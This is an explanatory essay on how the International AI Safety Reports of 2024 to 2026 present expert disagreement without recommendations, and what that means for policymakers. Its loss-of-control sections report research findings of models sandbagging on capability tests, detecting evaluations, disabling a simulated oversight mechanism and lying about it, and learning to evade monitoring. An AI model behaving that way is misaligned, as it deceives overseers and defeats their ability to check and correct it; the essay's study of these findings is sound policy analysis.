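# AI risk reports that present expert disagreement without recommendations, and how they affect policymakers

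## Reports without recommendations and what "experts disagree" can mean

A balanced report on AI risk sets out experts' competing positions on a question and does not tell a government which policy to adopt. International panels, legislative research services and think tanks all write such reports. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an early example, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), an interim report to which 75 experts contributed. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. On how quickly such AI will improve, the report says that "experts disagree on what to expect even in the near future".

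Suppose a minister has to decide this year whether developers must test their most capable models before release. From that sentence she learns that she cannot rely on a single forecast, but not how many experts hold each view, what would change their minds, or whether the dispute affects her decision at all (testing might be worthwhile whether progress is slow or fast). An official who wants to wait for better evidence can quote the sentence, and so can one who wants to prepare for the fastest case. The report does go on to identify the question behind the dispute, which is whether more computing power and data, with refinements of existing techniques, will bring rapid progress or whether that requires new research breakthroughs. This is useful to know, though perhaps more so for someone funding research than for someone drafting a rule.

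### Who writes balanced reports, and why they hold back

International reports avoid recommendations largely to stay neutral between states. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated the advisory panel for the 2024 interim report, and it is hard to imagine the nominees from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates agreeing on one law. Sometimes a panel's founders rule out recommendations in advance. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, follows the same rule.

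A legislature's own researchers serve different parties rather than different states. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only for the US Congress, serves members of both chambers regardless of party, and makes no policy recommendations. If its analysts took sides on a bill that divides the parties, they would be arguing against some of the people they work for.

Advisers and elected officials also have different jobs. Peter Blair was an assistant director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that Congress created in 1972 to advise it on technology and closed in 1995. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, he recalls that OTA tried to stay out of the part of a debate that depends on values, because a recommendation would have had to draw on considerations beyond the technical assessment. He says OTA made recommendations in its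 first assessment, realized that this was probably a mistake, and never made them again.

For *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal study at the Office of Technology Assessment, five staff members reviewed 18 of the agency's reports and judged that seven contained explicit or implicit recommendations. They also looked for a rule against making recommendations and found none. The founding statute did not prohibit them, despite in-house folklore that it did. Avoiding recommendations was therefore a custom, and authors broke it fairly often, perhaps without noticing. Think tanks are even less constrained, so when one publishes a balanced report, it has chosen not to take a side.

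### Four roles for an adviser

The American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four idealized roles for advisers in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, recounts his illustration in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of the book in American Scientist (2008). A visitor from out of town asks where to eat. The pure scientist only describes what makes a diet healthy. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever questions the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. The honest broker provides information on all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose.

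The honest broker tries to expand or at least clarify the scope of choice so that decision makers can narrow it by their own preferences and values, according to the definition that The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes from the book. In a later online series with the same title as the chapter, Pielke adds a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who disguises advocacy as science. He thinks a healthy democracy needs open advocacy. He also thinks committees do arbitration and honest brokering better than individuals, since hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy question.

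An honest broker sets out policy options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Most sentences that begin "some experts believe" don't do this, so a balanced report isn't necessarily the work of an honest broker. A panel that reports how fast various experts expect AI to improve is answering a question about the world, which is the arbiter's job. Learning that these experts disagree doesn't tell a policymaker which courses of action are available or how they compare.

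*The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), a CRS report, lists ways Congress could get more advice on technology, such as paying the National Academies for more assessments, but does not recommend one. Users of scientific reports have asked for something similar. At a London workshop in September 2023, about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors discussed how to make the IPCC's reports more "actionable". The UK government's *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop* defines "actionable" as giving information that helps someone understand how to act, and distinguishes this from telling them what they should do. United Nations University (2025) likewise says that scientific panels, including the one on AI, should avoid prescribing policy but produce work that applies directly to decisions.

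Listing options well is hard. OTA's staff found in 1993 that their colleagues usually analysed problems better than solutions. About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of their options, such as what each would cost, how well it would work, or what unintended effects it might have. Without that analysis, a list of options would have helped congressional staff about as little as a list of opinions helps the minister. Options usually came from a staff brainstorm or from the project director "sitting and thinking". The congressional staff they interviewed were split on whether problems or options deserved more attention, but nearly all said that a report that presents options must analyse them.

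A menu of options can also be biased, because readers are unlikely to choose an option they never see. One outside critic complained that OTA typically offered options for more federal intervention and neglected markets and the states. The staff team did not fully test this charge, but it found that only a few of the 18 reports included an option for less federal involvement. *Policy relevance and neutrality* records a broader complaint from critics who hold that the IPCC will always prescribe policy, if only tacitly. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke himself has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy.

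Jasanoff objects to the ideal on different grounds, arguing in American Scientist that advisers sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. Her example is Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which proposed allowing experiments on human embryos only up to 14 days old, a limit that most sides in a bitter moral dispute could accept. For expert advisers in general, she prefers the role of "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", people who disclose the limits of their information and the extent of their uncertainty. This fairly describes the aim of balanced AI reports, and it is the best defence of listing views. But someone else still has to work out what each view would imply for policy.

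In an experiment reported in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) showed Germans news items about school closures, domestic flights or wolves. In some versions, a scientist claimed that research proved a policy right. In others, the scientist offered the policy as one option and admitted that research covered only part of the problem. The second approach raised trust, mainly among readers whose own preferences conflicted with the advice. This supports candour about the limits of science, but because the scientist favoured a particular measure in both versions, the experiment does not show whether advisers should withhold recommendations.

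### Five things that "experts disagree" can report

Pielke uses a thought experiment to distinguish two kinds of political question. About fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to go down to the basement. The same people must also decide whether to permit abortion in their community. Better information about the storm will probably settle the first question, but no amount of new information will settle the second. Disputes about AI include both kinds of question and some others, and "experts disagree" can describe at least five different situations.

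The experts may disagree about a present fact. In 2024 researchers were debating whether scaling, or training models with ever more resources, had produced progress on fundamental problems such as causal reasoning. Such a question can be investigated with evidence that already exists or that someone could collect. The decision maker needs a test that both camps accept before they see the result, and a tester with real access to the models. DSIT's report notes that companies often do not give independent auditors the access they need for rigorous assessment, which is a problem a government can do something about.

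Forecasts are harder because nobody can check them in time. In 2024, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A minister can ask them for probabilities, dates, and the early signs that would show who was right. She can also ask which policies would make sense across the whole range of forecasts. According to the interim report, differing views of the risks often stem from different expectations about what society will do to limit them. An expert may therefore call a disaster unlikely because he assumes that governments will act. If the minister does nothing because his estimate is low, the assumption behind that estimate no longer holds. She needs two estimates from him, one with the policy and one without it.

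Experts sometimes disagree about what a word means. General-purpose AI's capabilities are hard to define precisely, so two experts can look at the same test scores and disagree about whether a model "reasons". One may mean that the model gets the right answers, while the other means that it gets them by a method that would also work on unfamiliar problems. More testing will not help until they say which they mean. A decision maker should ask them to restate the dispute in terms of tasks that a model can or cannot complete. She will need a list of such tasks anyway if a legal duty is to begin at some level of capability.

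Experts may also agree on all of this and want different things. Two experts might give the same odds that criminals will misuse a freely downloadable model, and expect the same benefits from it for small companies and university laboratories. One would still allow the release and the other forbid it, because they weigh security against openness differently. Post and Bienzeisler describe a similar conflict in the pandemic, when closing schools might have protected teachers and harmed pupils, and no scientific method could determine how to balance the two. In such cases the minister needs to know who gains and who loses under each option. Once she knows that, the decision is hers, and commissioning another study would only delay it.

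The last case is ignorance, which "disagree" describes poorly. Large models can have trillions of parameters, the numerical components that training adjusts, and even their developers cannot explain most of their inner workings. If experts give different answers about what goes on inside, they may be guessing, and polling more of them would produce more guesses. They hardly disagree about the state of knowledge, and the interim report records broad agreement among experts that better understanding should be a priority. A government in this position needs to know what research could find out, how long that would take, and which safeguards it could adopt meanwhile and revise later.

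A single headline dispute usually contains several kinds of disagreement. For example, researchers debate the likelihood of loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. That debate involves forecasts about the technology and about what governments and companies will do, as well as disputed facts about how well existing safety techniques work. Someone who reads only that the likelihood is contested cannot tell which of these to ask about first.

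### False balance and false consensus

Reporting a disagreement can mislead through false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or most experts favour one. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the standard study, and it examines how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Its underlying idea came from the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who wrote in 1998 that the rule of presenting both sides works for politics but causes trouble when reporters apply it to science.

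Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles. Of the 340 that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations explain everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific literature, as judged mainly by the IPCC's assessments. Most coverage followed the scientists in 1988 and 1989, but balanced accounts were the most common from 1990, as a small group of sceptical spokespeople became prominent. The study shows that press coverage differed from the science. Its claim that balanced coverage gave the US government room to delay is an inference, since a count of articles does not measure what any official read or did.

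Boykoff and Boykoff also measured coverage of what should be done. They found that 78% of 367 articles balanced cautious against urgent action, or voluntary against mandatory action, and counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem in climate reporting but objects that the paper does not separate what the science says from what ought to be done. The objection is a good one. Boykoff and Boykoff could point to a declaration by scientists in favour of immediate action, but how much a country should pay to limit warming depends partly on values, where a scientific majority has less authority. By the same reasoning, a report on AI can much more easily present false balance about a fact or a forecast than about a policy.

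A charge of false balance also requires a benchmark, which the IPCC supplied for climate change. The summary of the 2024 AI report sets "some experts" beside "other experts" without numbers. Those words could describe an even split or a majority of nine to one, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the balance is false.

The opposite error is to claim a consensus that does not exist. If the writers in 2024 had merged the slow, rapid and extremely rapid forecasts into a statement that experts expect fairly rapid progress, they would have given the minister a clear basis for planning but hidden the two cases in which her plan would fail. Jasanoff warns against hiding ambiguities behind "monolithic claims of scientific certainty". Bodies that need agreed texts are under some pressure to hide them. Geden (2025) describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a consensus that is both scientifically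 authoritative and politically legitimized, and the second aim could conflict with the first where scientists are still divided. Advisers can avoid this error and still speak up when the evidence is lopsided. Many of the congressional staff who spoke to OTA in 1993 thought that in a few cases the evidence would overwhelmingly favour one way of reaching a stated goal, and that OTA might then be obliged to say so.

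## The international AI safety reports of 2024 and 2025

The scientists who wrote the interim report were asked not to make policy recommendations. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio writes that the interim report makes no policy recommendations "as requested". The lack of recommendations is therefore not evidence that the scientists thought the evidence was too weak to act on.

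The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, according to techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. Bengio's team, which had had about six months to prepare it, delivered it at the AI summit in Seoul five days later. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio was then scientific director, announced it that day in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Updates followed later in 2025, and a new edition in 2026.

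### Who wrote the reports and who had the last word

Sixteen people wrote the interim report, most of them at universities and research institutes. Another 26 served as senior advisers, and 32 sat on a panel that governments and international bodies had nominated. The 2025 edition had 29 writers and 32 senior advisers, and the panel gained a member from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The nominees included professors and officials. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

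The panel helped to set the scope of the interim report and commented on the full draft, but could not veto any of the text. The writers collectively had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, and Bengio says it was important to him that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. Outside reviewers had a larger part in the 2025 edition. Fourteen companies reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as did 19 civil society groups.

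Both editions carry the same disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any particular writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. This is reasonable, since the contributors, in their own words, "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But it means that a minister can say 96 experts contributed to the report, but not that they, or even her own country's nominee, believe a given sentence in it.

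The writers also tell policymakers that it is up to them to decide how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. They do describe technical safeguards that "regulators can require", along with the limits of each. A regulator could turn these descriptions into a list of options, but would have to work out the costs and the legal form herself.

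### The pace of progress

Both editions give the same three possibilities for how fast general-purpose AI will improve: slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. In both, the writers attribute differing views to "some" experts and "others" without saying how many hold each, cite papers by number instead of naming their authors, and give no probability for any outcome.

DSIT's interim report traces the dispute to different interpretations of past AI progress. Some researchers think that rising test scores reflect real gains in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics answer that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, lacks causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world, and that scaling alone will not supply them. The report notes that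 the two views may be compatible, since models can reason less well than most people and still improve with each generation. It concludes that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

The 2025 report examined one part of this dispute much more thoroughly, namely whether developers can keep increasing the resources they use. Computing power for training the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest models would be trained with roughly 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The report compared this growth with the supply of electricity, chips and data, and with limits on how quickly chips can exchange information. For example, the largest training runs of 2030 would need between one and five gigawatts of power, and one company had recently bought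 a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. The report concluded that growth at this rate was probably feasible until the end of the decade, though not guaranteed.

These numbers are useful, but they measure what goes into a model. The writers acknowledge that it is unclear how much more capable the extra computing power would make it, which is what the experts disagree about. Readers therefore get growth rates for computing power and electricity, but no probability for any of the three speeds.

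Some evidence in the 2025 edition bears on the disagreement. Sceptics doubt that scaling will make AI reliable at long tasks. In a 2024 experiment that the report cites, Wijk and colleagues gave AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little oversight) and expert engineers the same open-ended AI research problems. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. The sceptics' case would be weaker if later models also did well at the longer tasks, and stronger if several generations of models did not. The report calls for better measurement of progress in general, but it does not name a result that should change either side's mind.

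The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. In the weeks after that date, before the report was published, OpenAI announced test scores for a new model, o3. In a note at the front, Bengio says that o3 achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on real work. The key findings still describe the possible pace of progress as "slow to extremely rapid", with a footnote that refers readers to his note. His admission is probably more useful to a minister than the range, because it shows that a named expert's forecast was too conservative.

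Both editions also decline to discuss how different regulatory approaches might affect the pace of AI development, although they state that it will depend partly on regulation, which ministers can influence. The rule against recommendations doesn't require this omission, because a report can estimate how much a testing requirement would slow development without advising governments to adopt one.

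### Loss of control

The wording on loss of control changed between the two reports. The 2024 report defined it as society no longer being able to meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. The 2025 report dropped the reference to harm and required only that no one have a clear way to regain control. Both reports described some experts as finding the scenario implausible and others as finding it likely. A third group thought the risk deserved attention because of its severity, and the label for this risk changed from "low-likelihood" in 2024 to "modest-likelihood" in 2025. Neither the change nor the percentage meant by either term is explained, so a reader cannot tell whether expert opinion moved or only the wording did.

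The interim report and the 2025 edition also differ in how they use a public statement in which several hundred AI researchers and developers called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The interim report cautions that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 edition lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign it, and adds that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2025 version makes concern about loss of control look better supported, although the statement had not changed.

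The interim report says the disagreement is hard to resolve because there is no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. It says expert opinion can offer some guidance but "cannot replace" research. That may be why the report does not count how many experts held each view, though some surveys do ask AI researchers for probabilities.

The 2025 section is a clear improvement because it breaks the disagreement into parts. An AI system would first need the ability to undermine human control. The report lists ten relevant capabilities, including deception, hacking and self-copying, and says that nobody knows which combination would be enough. The system would then have to use those capabilities, either because someone instructed it to or because it was misaligned, meaning it tended to act against the intentions of its developers and users.

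Misalignment has known causes. In one experiment, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the system learned to go to that place and kept going there after the coin had moved.

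Experts disagree about whether such errors will grow more serious as AI becomes more capable. More capable systems find more ways to exploit faulty feedback, and a system that can detect when it is being observed could behave well only then. On the other hand, training with human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs, and errors like the one with the coin usually become rarer when a system is trained on more varied examples.

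Mathematical work also supports this worry. An overseer who can interrupt a system might prevent it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. In some models, therefore, most of the goals a capable system could acquire would give it a reason to evade oversight. But some of the key models assume that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training, which is wrong according to the 2025 report. Developers choose the training to make some lessons much more likely than others. How much weight the mathematics deserves depends on how well they succeed, which researchers can study.

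According to the same section, nobody can rule out that systems will acquire the necessary capabilities within several years if AI progresses extremely rapidly, but this is unlikely if it does not. Much of the near-term dispute about loss of control therefore repeats the dispute about how fast AI will progress. A minister can first ask an adviser how fast they expect AI to improve, and then how they expect systems to behave if it improves that fast.

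The 2025 report also says more evidence is needed on which capabilities AI would need to pose the risk, on misalignment in current systems, and on when misalignment becomes easier or harder to correct. It says independent evaluators should do some of this work because companies have an economic interest in the results. Both the 2024 and 2025 reports describe broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable enough to pose the risk.

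### How the press and the contributors described the disagreement

Several news outlets made the disagreement the main story. rdnewsnow's *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory ‘remarkably uncertain’* (2024) put the disagreement in its headline. Global News' *Will AI help or harm us?* had the same opening, which said that experts cannot agree on the risk and that it is unclear whether AI will help or harm. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* emphasized the lack of "universal agreement". These outlets could have led with something else, as Hemmadi (2024) did with the pace of progress and the risks in *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*.

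The "no consensus" headline is accurate about the likelihood of the most extreme risks, but not about AI risks in general. The interim report describes fraud with AI-generated content as relatively well documented and bias as a well-evidenced problem. Global News mentioned these harms further down, along with the consensus that current systems could not escape control. The article's opening also changed the report's meaning. The report had said that very good and very bad outcomes were both possible, and that the decisions of governments and societies would determine which came about. The opening instead described uncertainty about what AI will do to us and left out the role of governments.

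The contributors defended the disagreement as informative. Bengio wrote in his foreword that dissecting differences among experts prepares the way for informed policy and stimulates research. The UK government described the approach as "deliberately inclusive of different views". DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser, calling the result "timely and authoritative". Computer Weekly quoted another adviser, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, as saying that public leaders needed to act on present harms and prepare for future ones although much remained unclear. Her statement, made in her own name, is closer to a recommendation than anything in the report.

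Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who joined the writing group for the 2025 edition, gave the most specific defence of reporting disagreement. He told Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, that "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because those are often the areas that need more work. His own topic supports this. Experts had long argued about whether companies should release models that anyone can download. Kapoor proposed asking about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do by other means. He cites a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, and points out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. By January 2025 the writers could report a high-level consensus that marginal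 risk was the right measure, although experts had not agreed on whether to release the models.

This defence mostly concerns research. Kapoor and Bengio both say that a map of disagreement shows what to study next, but a minister who has to decide before the research is finished needs to know what to do in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a risk and make some harms impossible to prevent. The dilemma is worse when risks emerge quickly. Cheating with AI in schools and universities, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year.

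The minister can calculate when the disagreement among experts matters to her decision. Let *p* be the chance that a risk arrives before the evidence is clear, *L* the loss that early preparation would prevent if it did, and *C* the cost of preparing. On average, preparing is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, a safeguard that costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion is worth buying at any probability above 1%. An expert who calls the risk "likely" and one who calls it "modest" would probably both support the purchase, so the minister need not settle their disagreement. But an expert who calls it "implausible" might mean one chance in a thousand, which is too low to justify the safeguard, or one in fifty, which is high enough. The report gives only the word, so she has to ask him what probability he means.

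The report mentions two kinds of policy that may reduce the dilemma. Under the first, companies or governments decide in advance which measures will apply when evidence of a risk appears. This postpones the burden of those measures until there is evidence to justify them, but it only works if the warning comes before the harm. The report also says that capabilities sometimes appear suddenly and that existing tests often miss hazards, so an early warning system could fail in the case that worries people most.

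Under the second, developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so uncertainty delays the release instead of exposing the public to risk. But no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and AI lacks the quantitative guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. A government that demanded something close to proof would in effect ban new models. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would have to decide how much is enough, and experts would disagree about that standard too.

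### Whether to wait for evidence

The dilemma between waiting and acting favors companies that don't want regulation. Where no rule exists yet, waiting keeps things as they are, so these companies only need the argument to continue. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies in this way to hold off regulation, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though they had anticipated severe harm in their own internal reports.

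*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes the demand for evidence, which it associates with harmful outcomes in the past. It cites an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst", and a 2024 proposal by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, *A path for science- and evidence-based AI policy*. An investor in AI companies and a group of mostly academic researchers can both ask for evidence, perhaps with very different policies in mind.

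This is partly an argument among the international report's own contributors. Stephen Casper and Bommasani were in the writing group for both editions, and six of Bommasani's co-authors wrote or advised on the 2025 edition. Kapoor, also a writer, told Ali that the debate had moved in recent years from evidence towards speculation about existential risk. If the people who described the dilemma disagree about how to respond to it, they could hardly have chosen a side in their shared text, even without the rule against recommendations.

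The case against waiting for more evidence is stronger because the companies that would be regulated control much of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, companies often share only limited information about their systems, especially before release. If a government will regulate only on strong evidence, these companies have a reason to withhold what they have, and waiting alone would not solve that problem.

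Bommasani and his co-authors, some of whom also worked on California's 2025 report on frontier AI, accept that calls for evidence have at times served as an excuse for inaction. They argue that when experts disagree about a risk, governments should speed up the research that could settle the question. Governments could encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers. To find out how easily criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which most companies' terms of service forbid. They therefore risk losing access or being sued for gathering evidence that policymakers say they are waiting for.

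Requiring disclosure is better than waiting, and it is also a form of regulation that imposes costs on companies before anyone has proved that their models are dangerous. But people who disagree about the danger can all support it, since each expects the results to prove them right. Bommasani and his co-authors similarly recommend agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings, because people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do once it does.

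The proposal leaves two problems open. Tests of today's models provide little evidence about future models, so they will help more with disputes about present facts than with forecasts. A government also still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it never does, funding research can become another way to delay.

### What the Seoul and Paris summits did with the reports

The week before ministers met at the Seoul summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the interim report would play a "substantial role" in the discussions there. Bengio's account confirms that his team delivered the report at the summit, but this does not show that anyone changed a position because of it.

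Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, and the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, introduced the full report in a similar way. In a joint foreword, they wrote that it laid the foundation for important discussions at the Paris summit, noted that experts still disagreed about AI's trajectory, and promised to keep working towards scientific consensus. At the summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance argued that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Ali describes the speech as a shift in US policy from safety to opportunity. Vance gave it a few weeks after the publication of the report, whose advisory panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce.

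Vance did not contradict the report, which had proposed no restrictions. A government could have cited the same pages to support passing a strict testing law or repealing one. The decision that most clearly followed from the two reports was to produce another. Their wider influence is unusually hard to trace because they recommended no laws whose passage one could check. Tracing it would take more direct evidence, such as a draft summit text that negotiators changed after reading the report, or an official who can name the decision it altered. The statements around Seoul and Paris contain no such evidence.

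## The International AI Safety Report 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February, about two weeks before the next AI summit, in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed. The report still "does not make specific policy recommendations", though several passages come close to giving general advice.

### What changed after the 2025 edition

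Bengio's team had issued two shorter updates in the meantime because, he wrote, the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication. The *First Key Update*, published in October 2025, described new training methods that teach models to work through a problem step by step (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). Leading systems could now complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The update also covered the dispute over whether such gains reflect real reasoning, and cited a finding that scores fell by as much as 65% when the questions were reworded. Citing this result is more useful than saying that some experts have doubts, because anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. The second update, in November, covered safeguards, and Bengio (2025) wrote in its foreword that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent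 harm.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed. Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope complements other work such as the UN panel's. This is sensible, but bias was among the better-documented harms in the earlier reports, and without it a larger share of what remains is in dispute. A minister who reads only this edition may think experts know less about AI's harms than they do, although it still covers fraud and sexual images made with AI, which are well documented.

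The other main additions were scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and skilled generalists. Bengio says they were meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

### Progress to 2030

According to the executive summary, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, a range that excludes almost nothing. The scenarios are more concrete, and the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets them out in full.

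| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What could lead to it | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly performs many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment falls, or no major new ideas arrive | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can use a computer and the web, but cannot robustly learn new skills | Growth in computing power brings smaller gains, and reasoning methods transfer poorly to new fields | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
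| Progress continues | Completes many professional digital tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome weaknesses such as the inability to learn on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals | Better algorithms and AI's own contribution to AI research add to the growth in computing power | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

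An official can check these descriptions against events, which she couldn't do with just the words "slow" and "rapid". She can also compare them with current trends. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems completed software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability, a length that had doubled roughly every seven months. After five more years at that rate, it would reach about 190 hours, a little over a working month, which is close to the third scenario. But the test tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, and an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. Experts also disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields.

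The report presents all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities, but the forecasts provide a few. In a pilot study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Seeing AI systems do this should therefore change people's minds, and the 2025 edition did not identify any such observation.

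With these numbers, the minister can weigh a safeguard's cost against its expected benefit. Suppose the safeguard would help only if progress accelerated this much, and would then prevent a loss of £1 billion. It is worth up to £200 million if the probability of that acceleration is 20%, and up to £80 million if it is 8%. Both groups therefore have reason to support it if it costs less than £80 million, and neither does if it costs more than £200 million. The minister needs to decide which group to believe only if the cost falls between those amounts.

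She still has to estimate the price and the loss herself. The scenarios describe what AI could do, and she has to work out what each would mean for her country, which measures would help, and how much risk the public will accept. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, supports this kind of work by giving officials a shared set of possible futures for developing and stress-testing policies.

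### Loss of control

The section on loss of control gives no comparable probabilities, only the statement that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". The 2025 report labelled the risk "modest-likelihood", while the 2026 report describes it as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The new wording is more candid but no easier to use in a calculation.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 explains expert disagreement about loss of control better than it measures it. Loss of control would require that AI systems have the ability to undermine human control, that they tend to do so, and that people deploy them where they can do serious damage. The 2025 edition also discussed the first two conditions, and experts disagree about all three. Governments have the most direct influence over deployment, which the report divides into the importance of the systems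 an AI interacts with, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take. For example, a system with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not.

Some experts who find the scenario implausible argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities. For the systems available in 2025, the evidence mostly supported them. AI agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a step towards copying themselves.

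Others rely on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, but the evidence gives this approach less support. Leading models could increasingly tell when they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. Another model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Penalizing such behaviour reduced it but could also teach models to produce outputs that evade monitoring. Researchers set up many of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use, but they do make a clean test result less reassuring.

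### Implicit advice to policymakers

Each section of the report includes a passage on "challenges for policymakers". Some of these passages only name a decision, such as how to assign liability when an AI agent causes harm. In others, the report calls contingency planning across multiple scenarios "essential", says regulators will need to consider frameworks that can adapt to rapid changes in AI, and says monitoring particular indicators of progress will be important. It also says policymakers who work on loss of control "must prepare" for it despite the uncertainty.

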